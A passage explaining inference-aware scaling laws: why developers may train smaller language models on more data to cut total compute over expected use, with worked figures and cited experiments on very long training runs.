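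In one example, a developer expects a planned 13-billion-parameter model to process 2 trillion tokens. Training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data to reach the same quality would cut total computing by 17 percent, or about 1.7 × 10²² operations. By the formula, the smaller model saves about 2.4 × 10²² operations in use, so the extra training must take about 0.7 × 10²². The savings would offset the extra training after roughly 600 billion tokens, less than a third of the expected use.

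Longer expected use can justify a larger shift toward a smaller model trained on more data. To match the quality of a 30-billion-parameter Chinchilla model over 10 trillion tokens of use, the option that needs the least total computing is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times as much data, which saves 28 percent. The developer has to estimate demand before training starts, so the extra training is wasted if few people use the model or a better one soon replaces it.

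The calculation also assumes that small models keep improving with very long training. To test this, Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models on up to 10,000 tokens per parameter, compared with about 20 under the usual rule. The models kept improving, but more slowly than formulas based on ordinary training runs predicted. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) likewise reports that researchers need data from unusually long training runs to fit a formula that takes later use into account. Its formula predicted model performance to within 0.72 percent, while the Chinchilla formula was off by 12 to 13 percent.

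More expected use of a model justifies more training, just as a factory owner might pay more for an efficient machine that will run for years. This is a horizon effect in the developer's investment. The developer decides how much to invest before the model exists, so the decision can't be evidence that the model is disposed to improve itself.
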